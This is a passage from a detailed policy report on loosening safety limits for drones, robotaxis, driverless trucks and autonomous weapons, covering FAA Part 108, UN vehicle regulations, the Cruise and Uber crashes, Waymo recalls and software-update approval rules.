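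AOPA also rejects the assumption that few crewed aircraft fly below 500 feet away from busy airports. Emergency helicopters, seaplanes and crop sprayers all fly there. The crop sprayers' association, NAAA, warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions would severely endanger low-flying crewed aircraft. Balloon operators objected too, according to DLA Piper (2025).

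The drone industry generally supports the wider permissions, according to the aviation magazine FLYING. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry's trade association, AUVSI, describes the existing waivers as a patchwork that has limited growth. Some commenters told the FAA that equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position would be too expensive and had not been shown to improve safety. Many commenters supported wider use of transmitters or beacons, and some wanted to make them mandatory for low-flying crewed aircraft. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots.

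The drone industry is divided, however. Some smaller companies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight under Part 107 waivers, with a person in direct control, and the proposal would end those waivers. According to DroneXL, the training company Pilot Institute warned that this could ground operators who had flown safely for years. A coalition proposed keeping a low-risk option for such flights, modelled on how the FAA had turned its waivers for night flights into a general rule.

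Drone operators would have to pay for sensors, and pilots would have to pay for beacons. Beacons on crewed aircraft would help every drone detect them, but a drone with a sensor could also detect a plane whose beacon had failed. AOPA's case for sensors is therefore strongest for heavy drones over farmland, because heavy drones would do the most damage in a collision and aircraft that broadcast no signal are common there.

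### What waivers can show about crowded skies

A waiver record can show that a company flew one route without an accident. It gives little information about what happens when many companies fly in the same place, because collisions depend on how many aircraft can meet. Ten drones flying in ten different counties cannot collide with each other. Over one town, the same ten drones form 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 drones form 4,950.

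The permit limits apply to each operator separately. Five delivery companies with 100 drones each could put 500 over the same suburb, which makes almost 125,000 pairs of drones that could collide. Traffic services should keep most of these pairs apart, but they would have to work at a density that was never tested under the individual waivers. The FAA would have some of the information it needs to judge the total, because it would approve each company's flying area and learn roughly how many flights the company planned per day.

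Drones of the same model can also fail in the same way. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, whose obstacle detection Amazon had described as "best-in-class", crashed into the same construction crane in quick succession, AOPA reports.

Part 108 would require operators to report flight hours for each drone, as well as unplanned landings, lost communications and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage. Unlike the federal crash reports for driverless cars, which omit mileage, these reports would allow the FAA to calculate failure rates. To judge the effect of crowding, the FAA would also need to know how many other aircraft were nearby.

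By 3 December 2026, the FAA had still not issued the final rule. It had sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July and faced a legal deadline of 7 December to issue it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The text was not public, so the right-of-way provisions may have changed. Meanwhile, the GAO, Congress's audit office, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

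The FAA is also starting a new phase of trials to study drones at airports and in controlled airspace. Daleo (2026) reported the plans in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* on 28 August, seven weeks after the agency sent the final rule for review.

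## Allowing driverless cars on more roads, at higher speeds and for longer hours

Driverless cars, like drones, usually start with narrow permissions. Adding streets, higher speeds or longer hours widens the car's operational design domain (ODD).

Engineers can write an ODD as a short list of statements. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Widening the ODD means changing at least one statement, but one change can affect many situations. A car designed for two types of road, four kinds of weather, and both day and night must handle 16 combinations. Adding motorways creates eight more, including motorways in snow at night, unless the company rules some out.

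When Shakeri translates the example into logic, "pedestrians are prohibited" becomes "no pedestrian is present". These conditions differ because road workers and the drivers of broken-down cars walk on motorways despite the ban. Engineers who relied on the logical version might never write a requirement that covers these people.

### Widening an ODD step by step

Suppose a company wants to take its robotaxis from city streets onto motorways. It could proceed as follows:

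1. It chooses the new condition as narrowly as it can, such as one motorway in dry weather at up to 100 km/h.
2. Its engineers look for hazards that the new condition creates, such as closed ramps and fast traffic from behind. They also check which existing safeguards depended on the old condition. Stopping in the lane when the software is confused may be tolerable at 30 km/h, but on a motorway it invites a crash from behind.
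3. They write requirements for these hazards and test the car in simulation, on a track, and on the road with a safety driver.
4. The company obtains permission. In California it may need to approach two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates vehicle safety, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates commercial passenger services.
5. It releases a few cars first, perhaps carrying only employees, and adds more as evidence accumulates.
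6. It monitors the results against limits that it set in advance.

For the last step, *Reining in the Risks of Robotaxis*, an article in Governing by two RAND Corporation researchers, suggests comparing robotaxis' crashes per mile with those of services such as Uber and Lyft in the same area. Where those data are missing, it suggests tracking rough substitutes for risk, such as the number of cars, the number of trips and traffic density.

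Every step after the second depends on the list of hazards. If nobody lists closed ramps, nobody writes a requirement for them or tests the car at one.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 shows what extending the requirements can involve. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway-type road but can ask a human driver to take over. The original version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

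In September 2020, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). That was four months before the original rule took effect, so the proposal could not draw on experience with cars approved under it. The UN forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, and it took effect on 4 January 2023.

The main physical problem is stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* with a constant deceleration *a* needs a braking distance of

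*d* = *v*²/(2*a*)

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so going from 60 to 130 km/h multiplies it by 4.7. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum distance at which the car's sensors must reliably detect an object ahead, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². The last column below shows how long the car has to react if it must stop within that distance.

| Top speed | Braking distance | Required detection range | Time left to react |
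|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 49 m | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 150 m | 0.5 s |

The required range grows with speed, but at 130 km/h it leaves only half as much time to react as at 60 km/h. A car can make up for a slower reaction by braking harder. If it took a full second to react at 130 km/h, it would need to brake at about 5.7 m/s², which is feasible on a dry road. On a slippery road, the regulation requires the system to reduce its top speed. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and takes half a second to react, a 150 m range is enough for only about 103 km/h.

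Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes if the driver ignores a request to take over, so that it does not have to stop in fast traffic. Changing lanes may put the car in the path of a vehicle approaching from behind, so the regulation adds requirements for detecting traffic to the side and rear. Even if the sensors detect no vehicle approaching during an ordinary lane change, the software must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

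A car at 80 km/h needs a gap of about 113 m behind it to move into a lane where others may be doing 160 km/h. The approaching vehicle can then stay one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 m/s². But the 160 km/h assumption is too low for a motorcycle doing 200 km/h on a German motorway without a speed limit. The European motorcyclists' federation FEMA asked in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcycle safety have the highest priority in these lane changes.

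Some requirements become less definite at higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a following distance, which increases with speed to 1.6 seconds' travel at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car follows the rules of the country it is in. Up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. At higher speeds, it must only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The drafters considered this hazard and accepted more residual risk, so the weaker requirement is not a specification gap. Their decision is easier to defend on roads that ban pedestrians, as long as few people break the ban or have a reason to be there.

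### The newer UN regulation

The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover fully automated driving, in which no driver needs to take over. They exist in two versions under separate treaties, only one of which requires its members to accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to the treaty without that requirement.

UN Regulation 185, the version with mutual recognition, had not taken effect by 5 December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to do so within about a month of the vote, but the treaty's process takes longer. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*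 counts 62 parties to the treaty, so 13 objections would block the regulation. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote, and all of those voted in favour.

Regulation 185 has no equivalent of the detection table in Regulation 157, because it relies more on the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft of the parallel global rules that Sidley analysed required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic. Its performance requirements were general. For example, the car's driving must not cause a collision.

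Under rules like these, a manufacturer that wants to go from 60 to 130 km/h must convince an assessor that its sensors detect hazards far enough ahead, but no committee has to rewrite a speed limit. This suits an operational design domain (ODD) that includes city streets, where a single table could never cover every hazard. However, it also gives the assessor less help in noticing that a manufacturer has halved the time available to react.

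### Cruise in San Francisco

In 2023, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were running hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco, some with nobody at the wheel. California's DMV had already let Cruise operate without safety drivers. In August, after a contentious hearing, the Public Utilities Commission gave both companies wider permission to charge the public for rides.

A week later, on 17 August, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise kept planning launches in other cities.

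On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | After the cars' light turns green, a pedestrian steps into the crosswalk ahead. The robotaxi is travelling at 5.5 mph. |
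| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi has accelerated to 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of it. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over them. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |
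| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on the pedestrian's legs. |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled, and Cruise initially focused on that driver's role. But the robotaxi had sped up while someone was in the crosswalk ahead, although California law requires drivers to slow down in that situation. It could also have avoided the impact by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane.

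### The pull-over rule

Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side impact. This reduced the risk that another vehicle would hit a car stopped in its lane, or that a stationary robotaxi would block an ambulance. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen an immediate pull-over because of public criticism of its cars for blocking streets. The published investigation does not confirm this.

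The rule failed because the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body partly hid them from its laser sensors, and the software had lost track of them. A side camera showed their legs throughout, but the software did not recognise a trapped person. The car stopped dragging them only because its wheels slipped, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

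A car that stays where it is will not drag anybody, even if every sensor misses the person underneath. Pulling over removes that protection, so Cruise's car should have been required to establish where everybody was before it moved. Instead, Cruise relied on the software to classify the collision correctly and had no independent check in case it was wrong. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

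The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. The check was missing from Cruise's own specification, even though traffic law already requires drivers to stop after injuring somebody.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November because the collision detection system might wrongly make the car pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023).

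### What Cruise disclosed, and what the expansion changed

Cruise also failed to properly disclose the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it by the time the company briefed officials and reporters on 3 October. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended at the impact. It meant to show state and federal officials the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept the DMV from seeing the full video. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

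The DMV reviewed the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the poor disclosure than to the crash. Cruise's omissions did not cause the pedestrian's injuries, but the company kept its cars running after the crash, which exposed other people to the same defect for about three weeks.

The evidence that the August expansion caused the crash is weak. The decision concerned paid rides, and this car was empty. It was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, not a new type of road. The expansion could still have made a crash more likely by putting more cars on the streets, but the DMV's fleet cut would have had the opposite effect. Estimating the net effect would require Cruise's daily mileage before and after August.

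The timing alone is weak evidence that the expansion made driving riskier, because a larger fleet would have incidents more often even if every new street were as safe as the old ones. If a fault appears once in 5 million miles on average, a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a month will take an average of about ten months to encounter it. A fleet four times as large would take two and a half months. City emergency crews had also complained about robotaxis dozens of times before the August decision.

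Koopman considers an earlier relaxation more important, which was the removal of the safety driver. A safety driver could have kept the car from moving off with a person underneath it.

### Waymo on motorways and in new cities

Waymo was operating in four cities in early 2024. It has since expanded to others, including Austin, Texas, and begun offering motorway rides, which its crash record on ordinary streets does not cover.

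In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, as had happened in Austin and elsewhere. FOX 32 Chicago's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* reports that in May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 robotaxis that might slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads but then drive into it. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* links that recall to flooded roads in Texas.

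Another recall followed in June, covering 3,871 robotaxis that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing the ramps to planned roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

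On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones from the next lane into lanes with active construction. They were already on the motorway, so better handling of closed ramps would not have stopped them. According to Waymo, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards. If the second explanation is right, a behaviour meant to prevent one kind of harm created another, as in the Cruise crash.

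Waymo restricted motorway driving again, and WIRED's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* reports that it kept all its cars off motorways while it worked on a fix. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to motorways on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one.

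Regulation 157 lists road construction among the very likely events that require the car to hand control to its driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to avoid the construction zone or drive through it safely.

### Which faults came from new conditions

| Fault | Where it appeared | Tied to a new condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck | City street | No |
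| Cruise car pulled over with a person underneath | City street | No |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | Several places, including a new city | Probably not |
| Waymo cars could drive into standing water | Higher-speed roads, with incidents in Texas | Partly |
| Waymo cars entered construction zones | Motorways | Yes |

The evidence is clearest for the construction zones, because Waymo recalled only cars that could drive on motorways without a driver. But 13 incidents do not give a failure rate without the number of motorway miles driven.

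The school-bus fault is harder to classify. Waymo had operated for years in California and Arizona, where drivers also have to stop for school buses, so the requirement was not new to it in Austin. More encounters with school buses could have revealed an old fault. The flooding recall covered higher-speed roads in general, and either the faster roads or the local weather could have exposed the problem.

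A review of the new conditions should have caught the construction-zone hazard, since roadworks are an ordinary part of motorway driving. But it could easily have missed Cruise's pull-over rule, which applied on streets the company already used. Before a fleet grows, somebody also has to re-examine the cars' existing behaviour, because with more driving even a rare fault is likely to hurt somebody sooner.

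Regulators may eventually give more specific guidance on both problems. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN group on automated driving that lists potential chapters, including work zones, behaviour after a crash and interactions with emergency responders (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

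## Removing the human supervisor

A safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging by seeing what had happened and keeping the car still, which takes no special driving skill. Supervisors do many jobs of this kind, and a review that covers only the software's driving ability will miss them.

### What a supervisor does

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal Uber test crash, describes the duties of Uber's test operators. Before each trip, they checked the car's sensors, cameras and tablet. They also had to keep the car out of heavy rain and snow, because the software checked only that the car was on a mapped route. On the road, they noted odd behaviour and took control in an emergency. Any driver also has other duties, such as talking to the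 police or helping somebody who is hurt.

The table gives an example of a written replacement for each duty. Most of these apply in only one state or to one company.

| Duty | A written replacement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to start | NHTSA bars Zoox's cars from driving in bad weather | A loose or dirty sensor on a clear day |
| Noticing odd behaviour | California requires continuous remote monitoring of the status of test cars with nobody inside | A car that reports no fault while it misreads the road |
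| Taking the controls | Arizona requires a driverless car to reach a safe state, such as a complete stop, if its driving system fails | A system that has not failed but is making a mistake |
| Helping after a crash | Zoox's 2025 demonstration needed staff who could travel to a stranded car and move it | The first minutes, before anybody arrives |
| Placing warnings | A temporary federal waiver lets driverless trucks use lights on the cab | Curves and power failures |
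| Talking to police | Arizona tells developers and state agencies to teach emergency crews how to deal with the cars | Questions that only a witness could answer |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crossing.

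By then Uber had made four choices that relied on this operator. The NTSB gives a date only for the last one listed in the table. The other three were part of the system's design.

| Choice | Uber's reason | What it left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Braking for anything Uber's software missed |
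| In an emergency, the software held back from braking for one second | False alarms might cause violent manoeuvres | Braking during that second |
| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing | None given | Anticipating people who did |
| One operator replaced two in September and October 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | Watching the road and taking the notes |

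Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried a second operator, who took notes on a laptop. This person was also a second pair of eyes and, as the NTSB points out, reminded the driver of what the job required. Removing this layer of protection was riskier because Uber had already weakened the others.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept treating the object as stationary or moving along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crossing only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did.

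With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected an emergency and began the one-second delay without alerting the operator. When the delay ended, it calculated that even the hardest braking it was permitted to use could not prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

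By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph or more without the delay, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. If braking had also reached the software's maximum of 7 m/s² immediately, when the car was about 22 m away, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph by the same calculation.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, when a British research centre repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

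### What the safety board concluded

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving, the operator looked down about a third of the time, including for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

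It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Research in aviation and industry shows that people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare. The operator in Tempe had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber knew that some operators broke its phone policy. Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, and although supervisors seldom reviewed the video, they caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber also knew that people stepped into the road away from crossings, a hazard that its software ignored. Uber trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

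Uber's specification left out the hazard, and the company relied on a person to handle it. This was not strictly a specification gap, though, because Arizona law already required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians.

Arizona relied on the operator too. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated cars without applying to the state. On 1 March 2018, a new order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing, among other things, that the cars could reach a safe state after a failure. Uber always had somebody inside, so it did not have to submit this statement either. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors to the crash, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

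California, by contrast, required a permit and special training for operators. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance that calls for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, above 25 mph. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review applications before allowing tests, and that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments and evaluate the assessments itself. At the time, 16 companies had submitted voluntary assessments to NHTSA, while 62 held test permits in California alone.

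Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators, a top speed of 25 mph and a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It had taken the company nine months to solve the technical problems that had justified switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, which could now stay on because Uber had changed its radar frequency. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. The company reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed.

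### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat. It began running some cars without monitors in January 2026. The change was so gradual that in August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without them.

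In July, Tesla's head of AI said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million miles by 3 September. That increase averages about 14,000 miles a day, which 100 cars could cover by driving 140 miles each.

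Even if "notable" includes every crash that injures somebody, 380,000 miles without a notable crash support an upper limit of only about eight such crashes per million miles. Tesla can also decide for itself which crashes count as notable. However, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four further crash reports that Tesla had submitted to NHTSA by July, one of them classed as a collision involving a remote operator.

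In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, posted in November, the pseudonymous commentator Motorhead (2026) calculated from the latest federal reports that robotaxi crashes had grown faster than mileage. Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators. If the calculation is right, removing the monitors could be the reason, but Tesla was also expanding beyond Austin during 2026, and unfamiliar streets could have had the same effect. Telling these two causes apart would require crash and mileage figures for cars with and without a monitor on the same streets.

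The Cybercab, which Tesla put into service in September, makes this relaxation harder to reverse because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla can put an employee back into a converted car within a day, but an employee in a Cybercab can do much less.

### Help from a distance

Companies that remove the person from the car usually keep people in a control room, and NHTSA made this a condition for Zoox. These people can do two jobs. In *remote assistance*, the car sends images and a question, such as whether it may pass a parked van, and a person answers or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a radio link.

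Neither a remote assistant nor the car's own software could have replaced the operator in Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe. Cruise's remote assistants took five seconds to connect after the company's 2023 crash, and a car at 30 mph covers 67 m in that time. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Remote driving covers more situations but adds hazards. The remote driver sees the street through cameras, cannot feel the car move, and reacts to slightly delayed images. If the link fails, the software has to take over mid-manoeuvre. Tesla's remote-operator collision shows that a person brought in to resolve a difficulty can also be involved in a crash.

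The number of cars per assistant determines what happens when many cars need help at once. Suppose 15 assistants look after 300 cars. Each car asks for help about once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 2.5 requests a minute, so the assistants are busy only a sixth of the time.

Now suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each car asks for help after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 15 requests a minute, so each of the 300 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. Each car drives for five minutes and then stands still for 15, so about 225 cars are blocking the streets at any moment. Preventing a queue would take about 50 assistants. That is more than three times the number on duty that morning, when they were mostly idle.

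Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation first. Each request was a sensible precaution for one car, but the company said afterwards that the surge had created a backlog and added to congestion. A permit that requires assistants to be "available" does not specify how many the company needs on such a day, so a regulator would have to ask how long a car could acceptably wait for one during a citywide failure.

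### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

When a truck breaks down on a US highway, federal rules require its driver to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles. The driver places one about 100 feet ahead of the truck and others on the side from which traffic approaches. A driverless truck cannot do this. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule a de facto requirement for a human on board, although nobody wrote it for that purpose.

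Waymo and the truck developer Aurora proposed warning lights mounted on the cab instead and asked for a five-year exemption. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, FMCSA (2023), invited comments that March. The request also covered "similarly situated companies" and other lights of similar effectiveness. FMCSA refused the request in December 2024. According to Truck Drivers US, the agency found it too broad and lacking the oversight needed to guarantee safety.

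Aurora challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court in early 2025. The agency itself granted Aurora a waiver on 9 October 2025 and renewed it in January, April and July 2026. The July renewal ends on 9 October, according to FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026). The waiver sets aside three requirements (FMCSA, 2026): the placement of warning devices, the number and type a truck must carry, and the use of steady-burning warning lamps.

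Other companies with driverless trucks can use the waiver if they notify the agency and meet its conditions, as Kodiak Robotics has done. This openness makes the waiver much like the exemption that FMCSA had refused. The main differences are that the waiver lasts only about three months at a time and requires companies to report crashes and share performance data.

Truck Driver News reports that 34 of Aurora's trucks used the lights and that nobody had reported a crash under the waiver. The useful measure is the number of roadside stops, not trucks or miles. If each truck had stopped ten times, 340 stops without a crash would support an upper limit on the crash rate of about one in 113 stops.

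The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objects to the lights because of trucks that stop within 500 feet of a curve. A driver can walk back and put a triangle where approaching traffic will see it before the bend, but a light on the cab stays with the truck. A fleet owner quoted by CDLLife adds that triangles need no power and remain visible after a total electrical failure. Such a failure could stop the truck and also put out its warning lights.

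The lights also have advantages, since they can come on at once and nobody has to walk along a motorway to place them. On a straight road with the power working, they may well protect people better than triangles. The objections concern particular situations, which the agency could address by, for example, requiring a backup battery or requiring trucks to avoid stopping near bends where possible. Some of the hazard would remain, because a truck that has lost power cannot always choose where it stops.

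In April 2026, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption that other carriers could also use. FMCSA requested public comments on the application in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). A longer exemption needs stronger evidence than a short waiver because the agency would no longer have to decide every three months whether to continue it.

### Human judgment over weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's rule on supervising autonomous weapons. FAS reports that the first version, from November 2012, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. The directive was meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

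Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to differ between a system that shoots down missiles and one that hunts vehicles, but it sets no minimum for a reviewer to check.

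Senior review makes up for some of this vagueness. Under both versions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it. Some types are exempt, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles.

The January 2023 version kept this structure. Breaking Defense describes its main additions as clarifications, a flowchart of the review process and a working group to coordinate it, with no major new limits on development. Michael Klare (2023), of the Arms Control Association, thinks the revision was meant to make such weapons easier to field, because project managers now knew how to get approval. A clearer procedure does not by itself weaken a review, but outsiders could not tell how strict the reviews were, because the department would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) how it was carrying them out.

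On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the order had a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. No public report of a signed revision seems to have appeared since then, though the department could have completed one without announcing it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that month about three possible effects of a hurried revision: faster fielding, compressed testing and less room for human judgment. These effects depend on one another, so considering each alone could understate the risk. If operators have less time to question a weapon's choice of target, thorough testing beforehand matters more, and shortening the tests as well would weaken both protections at once.

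The definition of an autonomous weapon matters as much as the review, because it determines which weapons senior officials see. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and notes that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A narrower definition would let some weapons skip the review, even if the review stayed as strict.

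Vendors can set limits of their own. In January 2026, the defence secretary told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against it. If vendors give up such limits while the directive is under revision, the department's own rules will have to cover the uses those limits prevented.

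## Changing software and company safety rules after approval

In June 2026, Waymo sent its robotaxis new software to keep them out of motorway construction zones. The update changed how the cars drove without changing their appearance. A developer can also relax a safety constraint through a software update, without physically altering the robot. Regulators, however, base an approval on tests and documents for one version of the software.

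A software update can also spread a mistake to a whole fleet overnight, whereas a mechanic who fits the wrong brake pads endangers only one car. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each drive 100 miles a day, and an update adds a fault that causes an incident once every 100,000 miles. The fleet will have about four incidents on the first day, probably before anybody understands the first one.

Requiring full approval for every update would delay urgent repairs, so lawmakers try to separate the changes that need a new review from those that don't. The table compares the rules for cars under a UN treaty, machines in the European Union and medical devices in the United States.

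| Rules | Which changes need a new review? | Who decides whether a change qualifies? | Who carries out the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that affect the vehicle's approval | The carmaker | The approval authority |
| EU machinery regulation | Unplanned changes that add risk and require certain new protection | Whoever makes the change | Usually the same party, but an outside body for some machines |
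| US change control plans | Significant changes that the approved plan doesn't cover | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration |

### Updates to approved cars

UN Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021. It applies only where an authority approves vehicle types before sale, which excludes the United States. A carmaker must show the authority that it has a proper system for managing software updates, and then receives a certificate with an expiry date.

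For each update, the carmaker then assesses whether the change affects the vehicle's existing approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists three things to check:

- whether the information submitted for the approval needs changing
- whether the test results still cover the vehicle
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects the approval.

If the update affects the approval, the carmaker applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) explains in slides for the carmaker Stellantis. Otherwise, the carmaker can release the update on its own judgement. It must still record the update's purpose, the approved systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its tests. An inspector can use this record to check the decision.

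Inspectors also need to know what software a car contains. Carmakers therefore give each set of software relevant to the car's approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN. According to the software company itemis, the carmaker must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to each number. The regulation covers updates made in a workshop or sent over the air.

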